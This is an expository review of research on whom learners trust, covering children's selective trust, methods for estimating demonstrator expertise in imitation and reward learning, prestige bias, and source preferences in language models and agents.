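Outside the laboratory, a child usually knows more about people than how often they have been right. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, compared the influence of accuracy and familiarity in 61 children aged three to five. The informants were a teacher from the child's own preschool and a teacher from another one. At first, children of all ages preferred to ask and believe their own teacher. They then watched one teacher name four familiar objects correctly while the other got all four wrong.

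Three-year-olds mostly preferred their own teacher even when she had been the one making mistakes. Four-year-olds trusted her more if she had been right, but had no preference between her and the other person if she had been wrong. Her mistakes reduced trust in her most among five-year-olds. The teacher's rating of how close she was to a child didn't predict whom the child asked.

The loyal three-year-olds may have been reasonable. Suppose a child has heard her teacher name fifty things correctly and then four incorrectly. The formula gives the teacher an expected accuracy of 51/56, or 91%, compared with 83% for a stranger who has given four right answers. The older children evidently gave the recent errors more weight than the formula does. That is sensible if people change, or if calling a spoon a duck is so odd that it suggests something is wrong. If the fifty earlier answers counted as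 only five, the teacher's expected accuracy would fall to 6/11, or 55%.

A robot in a care home would face the same choice. If it never discounts old evidence, it will go on trusting a nurse for years after she has become careless. But if it discounts old evidence too quickly, one bad shift could make it stop trusting a nurse with a long record of good work.

Social appeal loses some of its influence at about the same age. Tong and colleagues pooled experiments in which the more knowledgeable informant had negative social characteristics and the less knowledgeable one had positive ones. Three-year-olds did not prefer the more knowledgeable informant, but children aged four to six consistently did. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013), who tested informants' accuracy against their accent, also propose that children rely more on past reliability over the preschool years.

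Other cues still influence children. In Sobel and Finiasz's data, children accepted the more accurate informant's answer 77% of the time when a social or other indirect cue also favored that informant, and 55% when it favored the other one. These averages come from only 12 and 18 groups of children, and they combine weak cues with strong ones. Prestige and majorities can also sway children.

Confidence is harder to discount because it often goes with knowledge. Juteau (2025) notes that children prefer to learn from confident people over hesitant ones, and that very few studies have examined why. In *You seem certain but you were wrong before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) compared a confident but inaccurate speaker with a hesitant but accurate one. Children increasingly favoured the accurate speaker between the ages of four and five. The age at which accuracy outweighs other cues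 varies, but at four children begin to give it serious weight against most of them.

### Traits, knowledge or simple association

Psychologists disagree about how children come to choose the accurate informant. Hermes and colleagues think children infer a trait, such as "this woman is good with words". Sobel and Kushnir (2013) argue that children reason about what each person knows. Heyes thinks much simpler learning may be enough.

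In Heyes's account, the child gradually pays more attention to the accurate woman because her words match what the child sees, while the other woman's words repeatedly contradict it. When the two women later give different names to a new object, the child is more likely to learn the accurate woman's name for it, because the child was paying more attention to her. The child doesn't need to form an opinion of either woman.

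A group in Göttingen tested this by reversing the order of events. In *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, 42 five-year-olds heard two women apply the same new word, "Mido", to different objects, and only then found out which woman named familiar things correctly. Any extra attention they gave the accurate woman came too late to affect how well they learned her use of the word.

Of the 37 children who then chose one object, 29 chose the reliable woman's, and 16 of those 29 explained their choice by mentioning the women's reliability. When the experimenter removed the pictures of the women and rearranged the objects, 31 of 40 children chose the reliable woman's object. The children had looked at both women for almost the same time, about 28 seconds each.

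This is strong evidence against the attention account for many five-year-olds. It doesn't rule out every simple explanation, since a child might associate one woman with being wrong and then avoid her object. The children who didn't mention reliability chose the reliable woman's object no more often than chance. Yet 40 of the 42 could say which woman was better at naming, so some children evidently noticed the difference without using it.

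The same group later tracked children's eye movements. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, tested 139 children aged two or five across three studies. The five-year-olds were selective, and the researchers again concluded that they were judging the speakers rather than just paying more attention to one of them. The two-year-olds showed no selective trust, even when they only had to look at the right object. This wasn't because they couldn't learn words, since they did so in a similar task that didn't depend on anyone's reliability.

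Other researchers have reported selectivity in toddlers, but they often used only one informant. Toddlers tend to learn a new word better from someone who has named things correctly than from someone who has named them wrongly. Schmid and colleagues point out that it is bizarre for an adult to call an apple a car, and toddlers may simply learn less in strange situations. With two informants, every child sees the strange behaviour, so it cannot by itself explain why a child prefers one of them.

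Older children can also consider more than how often someone was right. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Einav and Robinson showing that children distinguish between people who were right on their own and people who were right with help, though a simple count of correct answers would rate them the same. It also cites evidence that incompetence in one area counts against people in other areas more than expertise counts in their favor. This asymmetry is understandable, because an adult who calls a brush a plate may be unreliable about almost anything.

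How much a learner can gain without such reasoning is a separate question. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners looking for rewards in a small maze. Some learners could watch an expert that had already practised for 120 rounds. They could do this for their first ten rounds, and then had ten rounds alone. None of the learners tried to work out what the expert wanted or believed.

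Some learners were more likely to move towards the expert. Others added a fixed bonus to the value of any action they saw the expert take. While the expert was there, both kinds earned more than learners that explored alone. After the expert left, the bonus continued to help. Followers that also kept an internal map of the maze continued to improve and eventually overtook the learners that used the bonus, but followers without a map did worse than learners that had never had an expert.

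The learners that used both a map and a social cue also developed maps closer to the expert's. So a learner can acquire some of an expert's understanding through its own exploration, without inferring anything about the expert's mind. But Keßler and colleagues used only one demonstrator, which was always good, and included no mind-reading learner for comparison. Their result supports Heyes's general point about simple learning, but it doesn't explain how a child decides which of two people to believe.

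The evidence from children fits a mixture of accounts better than any single one. Toddlers may rely mainly on association, which probably continues to influence older children. By five, many children can also judge whether a speaker is reliable and explain their judgement, even if they don't always act on it.

### Ignorant or unhelpful

The counting formula doesn't distinguish mistakes from lies. In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) proposed a Bayesian model in which the learner uses what an informant says to estimate what is true, and at the same time estimates whether the informant knows the answer and whether they want to help.

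Suppose, for simplicity, that each object has ten possible names. A knowledgeable and helpful person always gives the right one, a knowledgeable but unhelpful person always gives a wrong one, and an ignorant person guesses. Four right answers in a row are then very strong evidence that someone is knowledgeable and helpful, because a guesser would get all four right only about once in 10,000 tries.

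Four wrong answers are much more ambiguous. The unhelpful expert would always give them, but someone guessing would do so 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The conclusion therefore depends on what the learner assumed beforehand. If it assumed that half of all people know the names and 90% are helpful, the chance that this person is deliberately misleading is 13%. If it assumed that only half are helpful, the chance rises to 43%.

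Shafto and colleagues used their full model to reproduce several findings about children, including that recent accuracy can outweigh familiarity. They attributed the change between ages three and four to different starting assumptions about how helpful people are. This explanation fits the data without assuming that older children reason in a new way, but a good fit doesn't prove that children make the model's calculations.

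The distinction affects how much of a person's teaching a robot should distrust. If a care worker gives it wrong directions because she is new, it can still learn from her how to comfort a resident. If she misleads it on purpose, it should be wary of everything she shows it, including the things she gets right.

### Where children ignore the record

Young children often believe people who have already misled them. Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) had an adult hide a sticker and then direct three-year-olds to the wrong place. Some children heard her say the sticker was there, and others saw her mark the place with an arrow. All of them looked there at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, while those who heard her speak kept believing her. Jaswal and colleagues attribute this to a "highly robust bias to trust testimony" (quoted in Sobel and Finiasz).

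Children may find it easier to doubt an unreliable speaker when they have someone else to believe. Schmid and colleagues cite two studies in which preschoolers had met both a reliable and an unreliable speaker, but then heard only one of them name a new object. The children accepted the name whichever speaker gave it. Sobel and Finiasz pooled more studies and did find some selectivity in such cases, so the effect may depend on the details of the task. A child who does well in the two-informant experiment may still believe an unreliable person who is the only one speaking.

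The results for toddlers are the least consistent. Sobel and Finiasz describe an experiment by Krogh-Jespersen and Echols (2012) in which two-year-olds learned new words equally well from accurate, inaccurate and ignorant speakers, while other teams found that children learn selectively by that age. Across the literature as a whole, Sobel and Finiasz found that small samples didn't produce larger effects than big ones, which they consider somewhat reassuring. But they analysed only published papers, and journals have long been less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

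Many of the central experiments also come from a few places. Pasquini and colleagues recruited children from childcare centres in Buffalo, New York, and around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Corriveau and Harris also recruited in Buffalo for their first experiment, and Schmid and colleagues tested German speakers in and around a university city. Children raised with different expectations about questioning adults might weigh an adult's errors differently.

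Young children may also judge machines more strictly than they judge people. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds trusted robots and voice assistants according to their past accuracy, but generally trusted humans even when the humans had been wrong.

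## Track records: how a machine estimates a demonstrator's skill

A robot that learns by copying recorded actions often has to work out who is good at the task using only the recordings and a label on each one showing who made it. It lacks the known answers that the children in the two-informant experiment could check people against, and it can't read a statement of how often someone has been right, as a language model can.

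*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called ILEED. It estimates the best way to do a task and each demonstrator's skill at the same time, because each estimate helps with the other. A learner with some idea of what good work looks like can tell who does it and then follow those people more closely.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

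ILEED assumes that there is one best policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) and that people depart from it only by acting at random. A person's behaviour in any situation is then a mixture:

*probability of an action = ρ × its probability under the best policy + (1 − ρ) ÷ number of possible actions*

Here ρ (rho) is the person's expertise in that situation. When ρ is 1, they follow the best policy exactly, and when it is 0, they choose at random. If there are four possible actions and the best policy always takes the first, someone with an expertise of 0.6 takes that action 70% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4).

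Expertise can differ between situations, since someone who is good at washing dishes may be bad at vacuuming. ILEED gives each situation a short list of numbers for the skills it calls on, and each person a list of the same length for how good they are at each skill. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

*ρ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−total))*

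The programmer sets the maximum number of skills, and the system works out for itself which division into skills best explains the recordings. This partly settles what counts as a separate task, which a designer would otherwise have to decide by hand.

The computer fits the model by maximum likelihood estimation. It starts with random guesses about the best policy, the demands of each situation and each person's skills. It then uses the formula to calculate how probable each recorded action is under those guesses, adjusts all the guesses slightly to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeats this many times. Because this process can get stuck on a poor answer, the researchers ran it from 20 random starts in their simulations and kept the result that made the recorded actions most probable.

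The paper includes a worked example with two people and three possible actions. In one situation, the best policy takes the first action 80% of the time. One person does the same, but the other takes it only 40% of the time. In another situation, their roles are reversed. Behavioural cloning, which learns to predict what the recorded people did without distinguishing between them, averages their behaviour and takes the best action 60% of the time in both situations. ILEED recovers the correct 80%. It gives each person an expertise close to 1 where they are good and 0.14 where they aren't, because this makes the recordings more probable than the average does.

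Sometimes the recordings fit more than one estimate of skill. Suppose everyone takes the first of two actions 70% of the time. They could all be experts following the best policy. Or the best policy could be always to take the first action, and everyone could have an expertise of 0.4, following that policy 40% of the time and choosing at random otherwise (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.7). Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can rule out the wrong answer under conditions that include having the skills each situation needs specified in advance and having situations share skills. Lowering the estimate of a person's skill to fit one situation would then worsen the fit in others.

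### What ILEED achieved

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. In eight of those 21, the printed scores equal the best competitor's, mostly because plain copying was already enough to master the task.

In one simulation, one of ten demonstrators was almost perfect and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. On a grid game with obstacles, ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, while plain copying scored 0.18. A single expert was enough because the nine random demonstrators didn't agree with each other. However, plain copying scored only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were good, so filtering out bad demonstrators explains only part of ILEED's advantage.

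The gains were smaller with real people. Six operators of varying ability used a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Across seven combinations of their recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the best competitor. With everyone's recordings combined, both succeeded 78% of the time.

The researchers also tested the skill estimates directly, on chess endgames from a database of about 10 million games. They divided the players into five groups by rating, and ILEED put the groups in the right order without knowing the ratings or the rules of chess, although its estimates for the top two groups were almost identical (0.9328 and 0.9329). It ranked the groups correctly even though it played badly itself, losing the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move, compared with 4.0 for plain copying and 12.3 for random moves.

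Estimating each skill separately helps when people are good at different things. In another simulation, three demonstrators each did one of three tasks perfectly and the other two almost at random. The best of them scored 0.44 across all three tasks, while ILEED scored 0.70 by combining their strengths. When ILEED used a single expertise number for each person, it scored 0.19. But when all the demonstrators were perfect at everything, ILEED did slightly worse than they did (0.89 against 0.94).

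### When mistakes follow a pattern

People's mistakes are rarely random. A care worker with a bad lifting technique will probably use it every time. The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by assuming that everyone's behaviour mixes a good policy with a bad one, both unknown, and that people differ only in the proportions. A person's expertise is the share of their actions that comes from the good policy.

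The method starts with random guesses about everyone's expertise and trains a classifier to estimate who probably took each action. Suppose the current guess is that 90% of a nurse's actions are good and 10% of a porter's, with equally many recordings of each. A good action then has a 90% chance of being the nurse's, and a bad one has a 10% chance. The method can therefore convert the classifier's estimate of who acted into a probability that the action was good. It then counts how many of each person's actions look good, uses these counts as its new estimates of expertise, and repeats.

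This procedure sorts actions into two kinds but doesn't identify which kind is good. If it labels them the wrong way round, the worst demonstrator will appear to be the best. To prevent this, the researchers have an expert check five actions, although they found that checking one worked about as well. A simulated robot then practises the task, earning rewards for actions the system scores as good, while the scoring continues to improve.

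Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and swimming robots. In the main test, each robot had six demonstrators whose true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The method estimated these values with an average error below 0.004 and earned at least twice the reward of any competing method that learned from the same mixed recordings.

| Simulated robot | Plain copying | ILEED | Pan and colleagues' method | Competitor given only the good recordings |
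|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

The comparison with ILEED is less one-sided than it looks. ILEED learned only from recordings, while the new method could also practise. On the swimming task, ILEED's score peaked at 345 during training and then fell. The researchers also created the demonstrators artificially by mixing the actions of one good program and one poor one, which is exactly how their method assumes demonstrators behave.

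The skill estimates were much less accurate when the demonstrators were few and all bad. With two demonstrators whose true expertise was 0.05 and 0.15, the method estimated 0.19 and 0.29. It ranked them correctly but put the worse one's expertise at almost four times its true value. The average error was 0.14, compared with 0.02 when there were eight demonstrators. A robot that relied on these estimates to decide whether anyone was worth copying could be badly misled.

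The final rewards were hardly affected, at 6,051 with two demonstrators and 6,147 with eight. But the researchers had helped by telling the system to treat only the highest-scoring tenth of the recorded actions as good during practice, because they knew that a tenth really were good. In a test with six bad demonstrators, treating a fifth as good instead cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,756. Using a twentieth did little harm, so a cautious guess might be safe, but someone would first have to suspect that most of the recordings were bad.

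A skilled demonstration can also be useless to a robot with a different body. For example, a robot arm with three joints may be unable to follow a path recorded on an arm with seven. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) therefore score each demonstration separately on whether the learner can follow it and on how good it is. The first score depends on how far the learner strays from the demonstrated path when it tries to reproduce it in simulation.

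### Choosing which teacher to ask

A system that learns from people's comparisons, as in RLHF, can estimate how reliable each person is and choose whom to ask next, but most don't. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that developers have modelled all their raters as one person even after finding that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

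The usual model of a teacher is the Boltzmann model, which makes mistakes more likely when two options are close in value:

*chance of preferring the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap))*

The gap is the difference in value (utility) between the options, and β is the teacher's rationality. A larger β makes choices less random here, the opposite of its effect in the similarity model described earlier. A teacher with a β of 0 is guessing. For a gap of 1, a teacher prefers the better option 62% of the time if β is 0.5 and 95% of the time if β is 3.

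| Teacher's rationality (β) | Prefers the better option when the gap is 1 | When the gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 50.7% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

Treating teachers of different skill as one teacher distorts the result. Suppose half the answers come from teachers with a β of 0.5 and half from teachers with a β of 3. When the gap between the options is 1, the group prefers the better option 79% of the time, as a single teacher with a β of 1.3 would. When the gap is 2, it does so 86% of the time, which matches a β of only 0.9. No single β fits both results, and Freedman and colleagues cite a general proof that one Boltzmann model can't represent a mixture of them.

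Rationality can be estimated from a teacher's answers, but a careless teacher with a strong preference can look just like a careful one with a weak preference, because the formula depends on β multiplied by the gap. Freedman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing teachers on the same pair of options, one of which is known to be better. In a test on two simulated teachers, with β values of 0.01 and 1, their estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061. They call this accurate, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is large on that scale.

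The hidden utility bandit is a problem designed for studying which teacher to ask and when. In an ordinary bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In the hidden version, each machine produces an item whose value counts towards the player's score, but the player never sees that value. Instead of using a machine, the player can use a turn to ask a teacher which of two items is better, and some teachers charge for answering.

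Active teacher selection tracks the probability of each possible set of values. Before every turn, it simulates many possible futures to decide whether to act or ask a teacher, and which teacher to ask.

In one test, a system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three simulated professors which types of paper were more relevant. Active selection earned more than systems that asked questions only during a fixed opening period. This comparison overstates its advantage, because those systems relied on a professor with a β of 0.01, whose answers were barely better than coin flips. A fairer comparison used the same planning method but assigned the professor at random. That version usually failed to identify the best conference, so choosing the professor did matter.

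Asking a teacher also has to be worth the price. In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a symptom survey ($1.20), an antigen test ($42) and a PCR test ($62). A strategy that vaccinated people without testing earned slightly more during the trial but never identified the best vaccine. Active selection identified it with few tests.

### The most rational teacher is not always the most informative

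*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system can sometimes learn more by asking a less rational teacher. A perfectly rational teacher always prefers the better option, however small the difference, so asking about the same two options again teaches the system nothing. A teacher who makes some mistakes will make more of them when the options are close, so the rate of mistakes reveals the size of the gap.

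The size of the difference between two values can matter as much as their order. In the conference example, the student's best choice depends on how much more relevant applied papers are than benchmark papers. One conference is best if their values are 8 and 5, and another is best if they are 6 and 5. The professor with a β of 50 gives the same answer in both cases.

The professor with a β of 0.01 could help here in principle, as Freedman and colleagues suggest, but only slightly. Distinguishing the table's 50.2% from its 50.7% would take tens of thousands of questions. A moderately unreliable teacher is the most useful for measuring a gap, and one with a β of 0.5 would need only a few dozen questions.

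Barnett and colleagues tested this on a restaurant-recommendation task with 21 simulated teachers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing the most informative teacher for each question gave more accurate results than always asking the most rational one. On average, it was best to ask a highly rational teacher at first, to learn which features were good or bad, and a less rational one later, to learn how much those features mattered.

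This depends on people making the kind of mistakes the formula predicts. If a nurse answers wrongly one time in ten because she is tired and misreads the question, she will do so even when one option is far better, and the system will infer that she hardly cares which option it chooses. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out systematic biases. Asking a careful person how much better one option is would often be simpler, but the teachers in these models can only say which they prefer.

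### When a different goal looks like a lack of skill

ILEED assumes one best policy, and both studies of teacher selection assume that everyone has the same underlying values. These assumptions are reasonable for a task like putting a nut on a rod, but they fail when people want different things, because the system then treats disagreement as error.

Suppose ten care workers have each decided ten times what to do when a resident with poor balance wants to walk to the garden. Nine always guide her back to her chair. The tenth gives more weight to the resident's independence, so he always takes her arm and goes with her. All ten workers do what they intend to do.

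ILEED's model allows two explanations of the recordings. If the chair is the right choice, nine workers are perfect and the tenth is best modeled as choosing at random, so each of her ten decisions had a probability of one half. If the garden is right, the tenth worker is perfect and the other nine were choosing at random, so each of their 90 decisions had a probability of one half. The first explanation makes the recordings more than a trillion trillion times as probable, so ILEED learns always to choose the chair and estimates the tenth worker's expertise at about zero.

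Plain copying would have gone to the garden one time in ten, so here the method designed to tell people apart has removed a minority view that a cruder method would have kept. This happens whether or not the tenth worker is right. In the grid game, one expert could stand out from nine other demonstrators because those nine were acting at random. Here the other nine agree with one another, so they all look to the method like experts.

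The Boltzmann model has the same problem. If the system rates the chair higher but the resident prefers the garden nine times out of ten, the best-fitting β for her is 0. The system will then learn nothing from her answers and gain nothing by asking her again. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of rationality could lead a system to ask some groups too rarely. This bias would be hard to correct because the system would collect little further evidence from the people it had misjudged.

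ILEED's successor, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024), models each person's goal as the true goal plus a personal deviation, and uses a separate number for how consistently the person pursues their own goal. This model would count the tenth worker as consistent, which is an improvement, but it would still treat her deviation as inaccuracy.

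The recordings can't show that the nine workers are inaccurate, because a person's behaviour depends on the sum of the true goal and their deviation from it. Taking the nine workers' goal as the true one fits the recordings exactly as well as taking the tenth's. The method adjusts its estimate of the true goal towards everyone's behaviour, giving more weight to more consistent people. With nine equally consistent people on one side, the estimate favours the chair.

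Pan and colleagues' method might correctly sort the workers' actions into two kinds, but someone would then have to check its labels and say which kind is good. It would rate nine workers as experts if the manager answered and as incompetent if the resident did. A single check is a convenient way to settle which walking style is better, but on a question of values it lets one person make the whole decision.

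The machine should therefore relax the assumption that everyone shares one correct goal. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) define expertise as how well people's choices serve their own objectives. By this definition, the tenth worker is as skilled as her colleagues. They estimate each person's objective and skill together, and warn that methods which recognise only one way of being an expert can label people with other strategies as novices.

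In simulations, this approach produced errors about a hundredth the size of those from methods that started with wrong assumptions about a person's goals and skill. But it makes expertise a much weaker reason to copy someone, because a worker who reliably ignores the call bell may be an expert at avoiding work. The robot also ends up with ten sets of goals and no rule for combining them. It can't copy the person whose goals are most like its own, because it has none.

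It can also be hard to tell an unusual goal from a lack of skill. Suppose another worker takes the resident to the garden only on some days. The worker may be careless, or she may go only when the path is dry. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' robot can consider only goals built from features its designers gave it. If those features don't include whether the path is dry, her good judgement will look like carelessness to the robot.

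## Prestige and authority

A robot that can't tell from recordings who is skilled may still be able to see whom other people watch. If colleagues stop to look whenever one nurse lifts a resident, she is probably good at lifting. Researchers use the term prestige bias for a preference for copying people whom others attend to, defer to or admire. Prestige here is narrower than in everyday use, since someone with a grand title has none if nobody chooses to learn from them.

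In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) distinguish prestige bias from two other ways of choosing a good person to imitate. A learner can watch people work and judge their skill directly, but this takes time and some knowledge of the job. It can also look at the rewards of success, such as wealth or, in one society, bigger yams. With prestige bias, the learner needs neither kind of evidence because it relies on the judgement of other learners.

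### Why attention might track skill

Henrich and Gil-White argue in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that, because people differ in skill, learners gain by copying the best. Copying a complicated skill well takes long periods of close contact, so learners compete to be near the best hunter, for example, and offer praise, favours and deference in return. The most skilled people therefore gather the largest followings. A newcomer who can't tell good hunting from bad can still see who has a large following, and can use that to choose a teacher with little effort. Competence is often difficult or impossible to assess directly, as Jiménez and Mesoudi point out in *Prestige-biased social learning* (2019), so this shortcut could be useful in many fields.

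The theory applies only to deference that people give freely. Dominance is rank that someone takes by force or threat, and it is little evidence of whether that person is worth copying. The two can look alike. Care workers may fall silent for a manager because she writes the rota, and for an experienced nurse because they want to hear her. A robot could tell these apart by noticing whom people seek out when they don't have to, and whose methods they still use after that person has gone home.

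Evidence from small-scale societies on whether prestige is linked to skill or knowledge is mixed. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) cites studies that link respect to skills such as hunting, and one that found no link between prestige and knowledge of plants. Without an experiment, such studies also can't show that people copied someone because others respected that person.

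### Ten seconds of attention

Chudek and colleagues ran the first direct test with children. In their first experiment, 23 three- and four-year-olds watched a film of two adults playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders stood between the adults and watched only one of them for ten seconds, without nodding, smiling or otherwise showing approval. The children then saw each adult alone, choosing how to use a new toy, which coloured water to drink and which object to call a "stroop", and faced the same choices themselves. They had also seen the adults choose between crackers before the bystanders appeared.

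The odds of a child copying an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult. In a choice between two people, this corresponds to copying the watched one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was clearest for the toy and absent for the word, though the estimates for single tasks are very rough because there were so few children.

The second experiment tested whether the effect carried over from one domain to another. In it, 48 children saw three bystanders watch one of two women either using objects, such as crayons and building toys, or eating and drinking. The children later copied the watched woman about 69% of the time when the choice was in the same domain, but only about 52% of the time, no better than chance, when it was in the other.

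The children seemed unaware of what had influenced them. When asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 of the 48 named one of the women, and 12 of those 22 were right. The children also didn't prefer the watched woman as a playmate.

Chudek and colleagues argue that the bystanders' gaze can't just have made one woman more memorable, because the children would then have copied her in both domains. This is reasonable, but it doesn't exclude every simple mechanism. A child could have associated the watched woman with toys in particular. Heyes urges researchers in this field to take explanations from the study of attention and animal learning seriously. The bystanders also turned away from the other woman, so the children may have been avoiding her. Brand and colleagues mention a larger study in which children were no more likely to copy a high-prestige adult's irrelevant actions than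 a low-prestige adult's.

### What adults do when they can see the scores

If people use prestige only as a substitute for knowing who is skilled, they should stop relying on it once they can see who is skilled. Brand and colleagues tested this with 269 adults who took a 100-question quiz online in groups of up to ten. On each question, players could answer for themselves or copy someone else in their group. The researchers defined a player's prestige as the number of times others had copied that player in the first 40 questions.

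The quiz had three versions. In the control version, players choosing whom to copy in the first round saw only random ID numbers, so the counts of how often each player was copied did not indicate who knew more. In the other two, they saw scores, which made the counts a fair guide to knowledge. For the remaining 60 questions, players who wanted to copy had to choose one kind of information to look at.

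| Version | Choice of information in the second round | Estimated chance of picking the copying count (89% interval) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Meaningless count or ID number | 83% (45–97%) | 66.9% |
| Prestige | Informative count or ID number | 96% (79–99%) | 69.7% |
| Success | Informative count or first-round score | 3% (0–14%) | 69.5% |

The last row supports the theory well, since players who could see scores had almost no interest in who was popular. The first row is less reassuring. Brand and colleagues correctly conclude that there is no strong evidence of a preference for the meaningless count, but their best estimate is that players picked it about five times in six. The experiment therefore shows that people abandon prestige when they have something better, but leaves it uncertain whether they can recognise worthless prestige.

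Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012) had earlier found, in *Adult learners in a novel environment use prestige-biased social learning*, that adults designing an object on a computer used others' viewing times as often as actual scores, even though the researchers had made up the viewing times. Brand and colleagues note that participants in that study saw scores only in the final trials, when they may already have been used to relying on viewing times. In another study by Brand's group, members of established clubs in Cornwall chose the person with the best quiz score, rather than the member they respected most, to answer a bonus round for them.

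Prestige also made little difference to scores. The averages didn't reliably differ between the three versions, partly because players copied on only 9% to 15% of second-round questions.

### When the cue fails

Attention lags behind changes in skill. A nurse who taught half the staff to lift patients may keep her following for years after safer techniques have replaced hers, because people notice a change in someone's reputation more easily than a change in best practice. A track record can also go out of date, but a learner can discount old results, whereas it can't easily tell how old the reasons for someone's reputation are.

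Henrich and Gil-White predicted that prestigious people would also have influence beyond their expertise. The preschoolers in Chudek's study were more selective than this, at least between toys and food. But toys and food are very different domains, and a robot would have to judge more similar ones, such as whether a nurse known for her wound care is also a good person to imitate when comforting the bereaved.

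The most serious failure comes from feedback. Suppose one of two nurses is better at calming distressed residents, and each newcomer who watches both has a 60% chance of identifying the better one. If ten newcomers judge independently and seven choose one nurse, Ann, the odds that she is the better nurse are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁴, or about five to one, which is a probability of 84%.

Now suppose that only the first newcomer judges independently, and each later one follows whichever nurse has more followers, so all ten end up with the same nurse. A robot that treated these as ten independent judgements would be 98% sure that she was the better nurse, but the true figure is still 60%, because the other nine added no information. More newcomers wouldn't help. Even with a hundred, the worse nurse would come out ahead 40% of the time, compared with about 2% if they all judged independently.

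Similarly, in the quiz, five players were each copied more than 40 times, while 91 were never copied. Where scores were visible, popularity was related to knowledge. But the three best players in the experiment, who all scored over 90%, happened to be in control groups, where others copied them only two, three and five times.

### Which sources language models favour

Language models learn from text in which people constantly defer to experts, institutions and famous names, so they might do the same. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each model saw two tables that gave different values for one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person, and had to choose an answer. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the model's answer probabilities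 changed.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, which is close to prestige bias in the technical sense. An academic title had only a weak effect.

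Repetition could overturn this order. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's table, although the second copy added no evidence. The shift averaged 30 percentage points. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original order. Retraining a small Gemma model and giving it such an instruction removed up to 79% of the effect.

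A developer can't reliably discover which kinds of source a model favours by asking it. In 38 of 195 comparisons, Schuster and colleagues found that a model rated one kind of source as more credible when asked, but favoured the opposite kind when resolving conflicts.

The reputations of real sources also influence language models. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that language-model agents (systems that act for a user) have strong and sometimes irrational preferences for particular sources. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, measured how much users lose because of such preferences. They had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas, even when the items met the same requirements and appeared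 in the same position. For example, ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement and the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Swapping the source labels while keeping the titles and descriptions fixed also changed the agents' choices, so the differences didn't come only from the items.

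Song and colleagues show how training can create this habit. When the better item in the training examples came more often from one source, the model learned to prefer that source. Balancing the examples could reduce an existing preference. They warn that agents' choices may later become training data. A site that agents had chosen would then become more visible, which would lead agents to choose it again, as with the nurse and her followers.

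Similarly, *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that a language model reviewing papers rated identical manuscripts higher when they appeared to come from prestigious universities. The effects of authors' demographics were often small and sometimes reversed, perhaps because developers had trained models to avoid such bias, but there was no sign of a similar correction for institutional prestige.

### Experts, seniors and famous names

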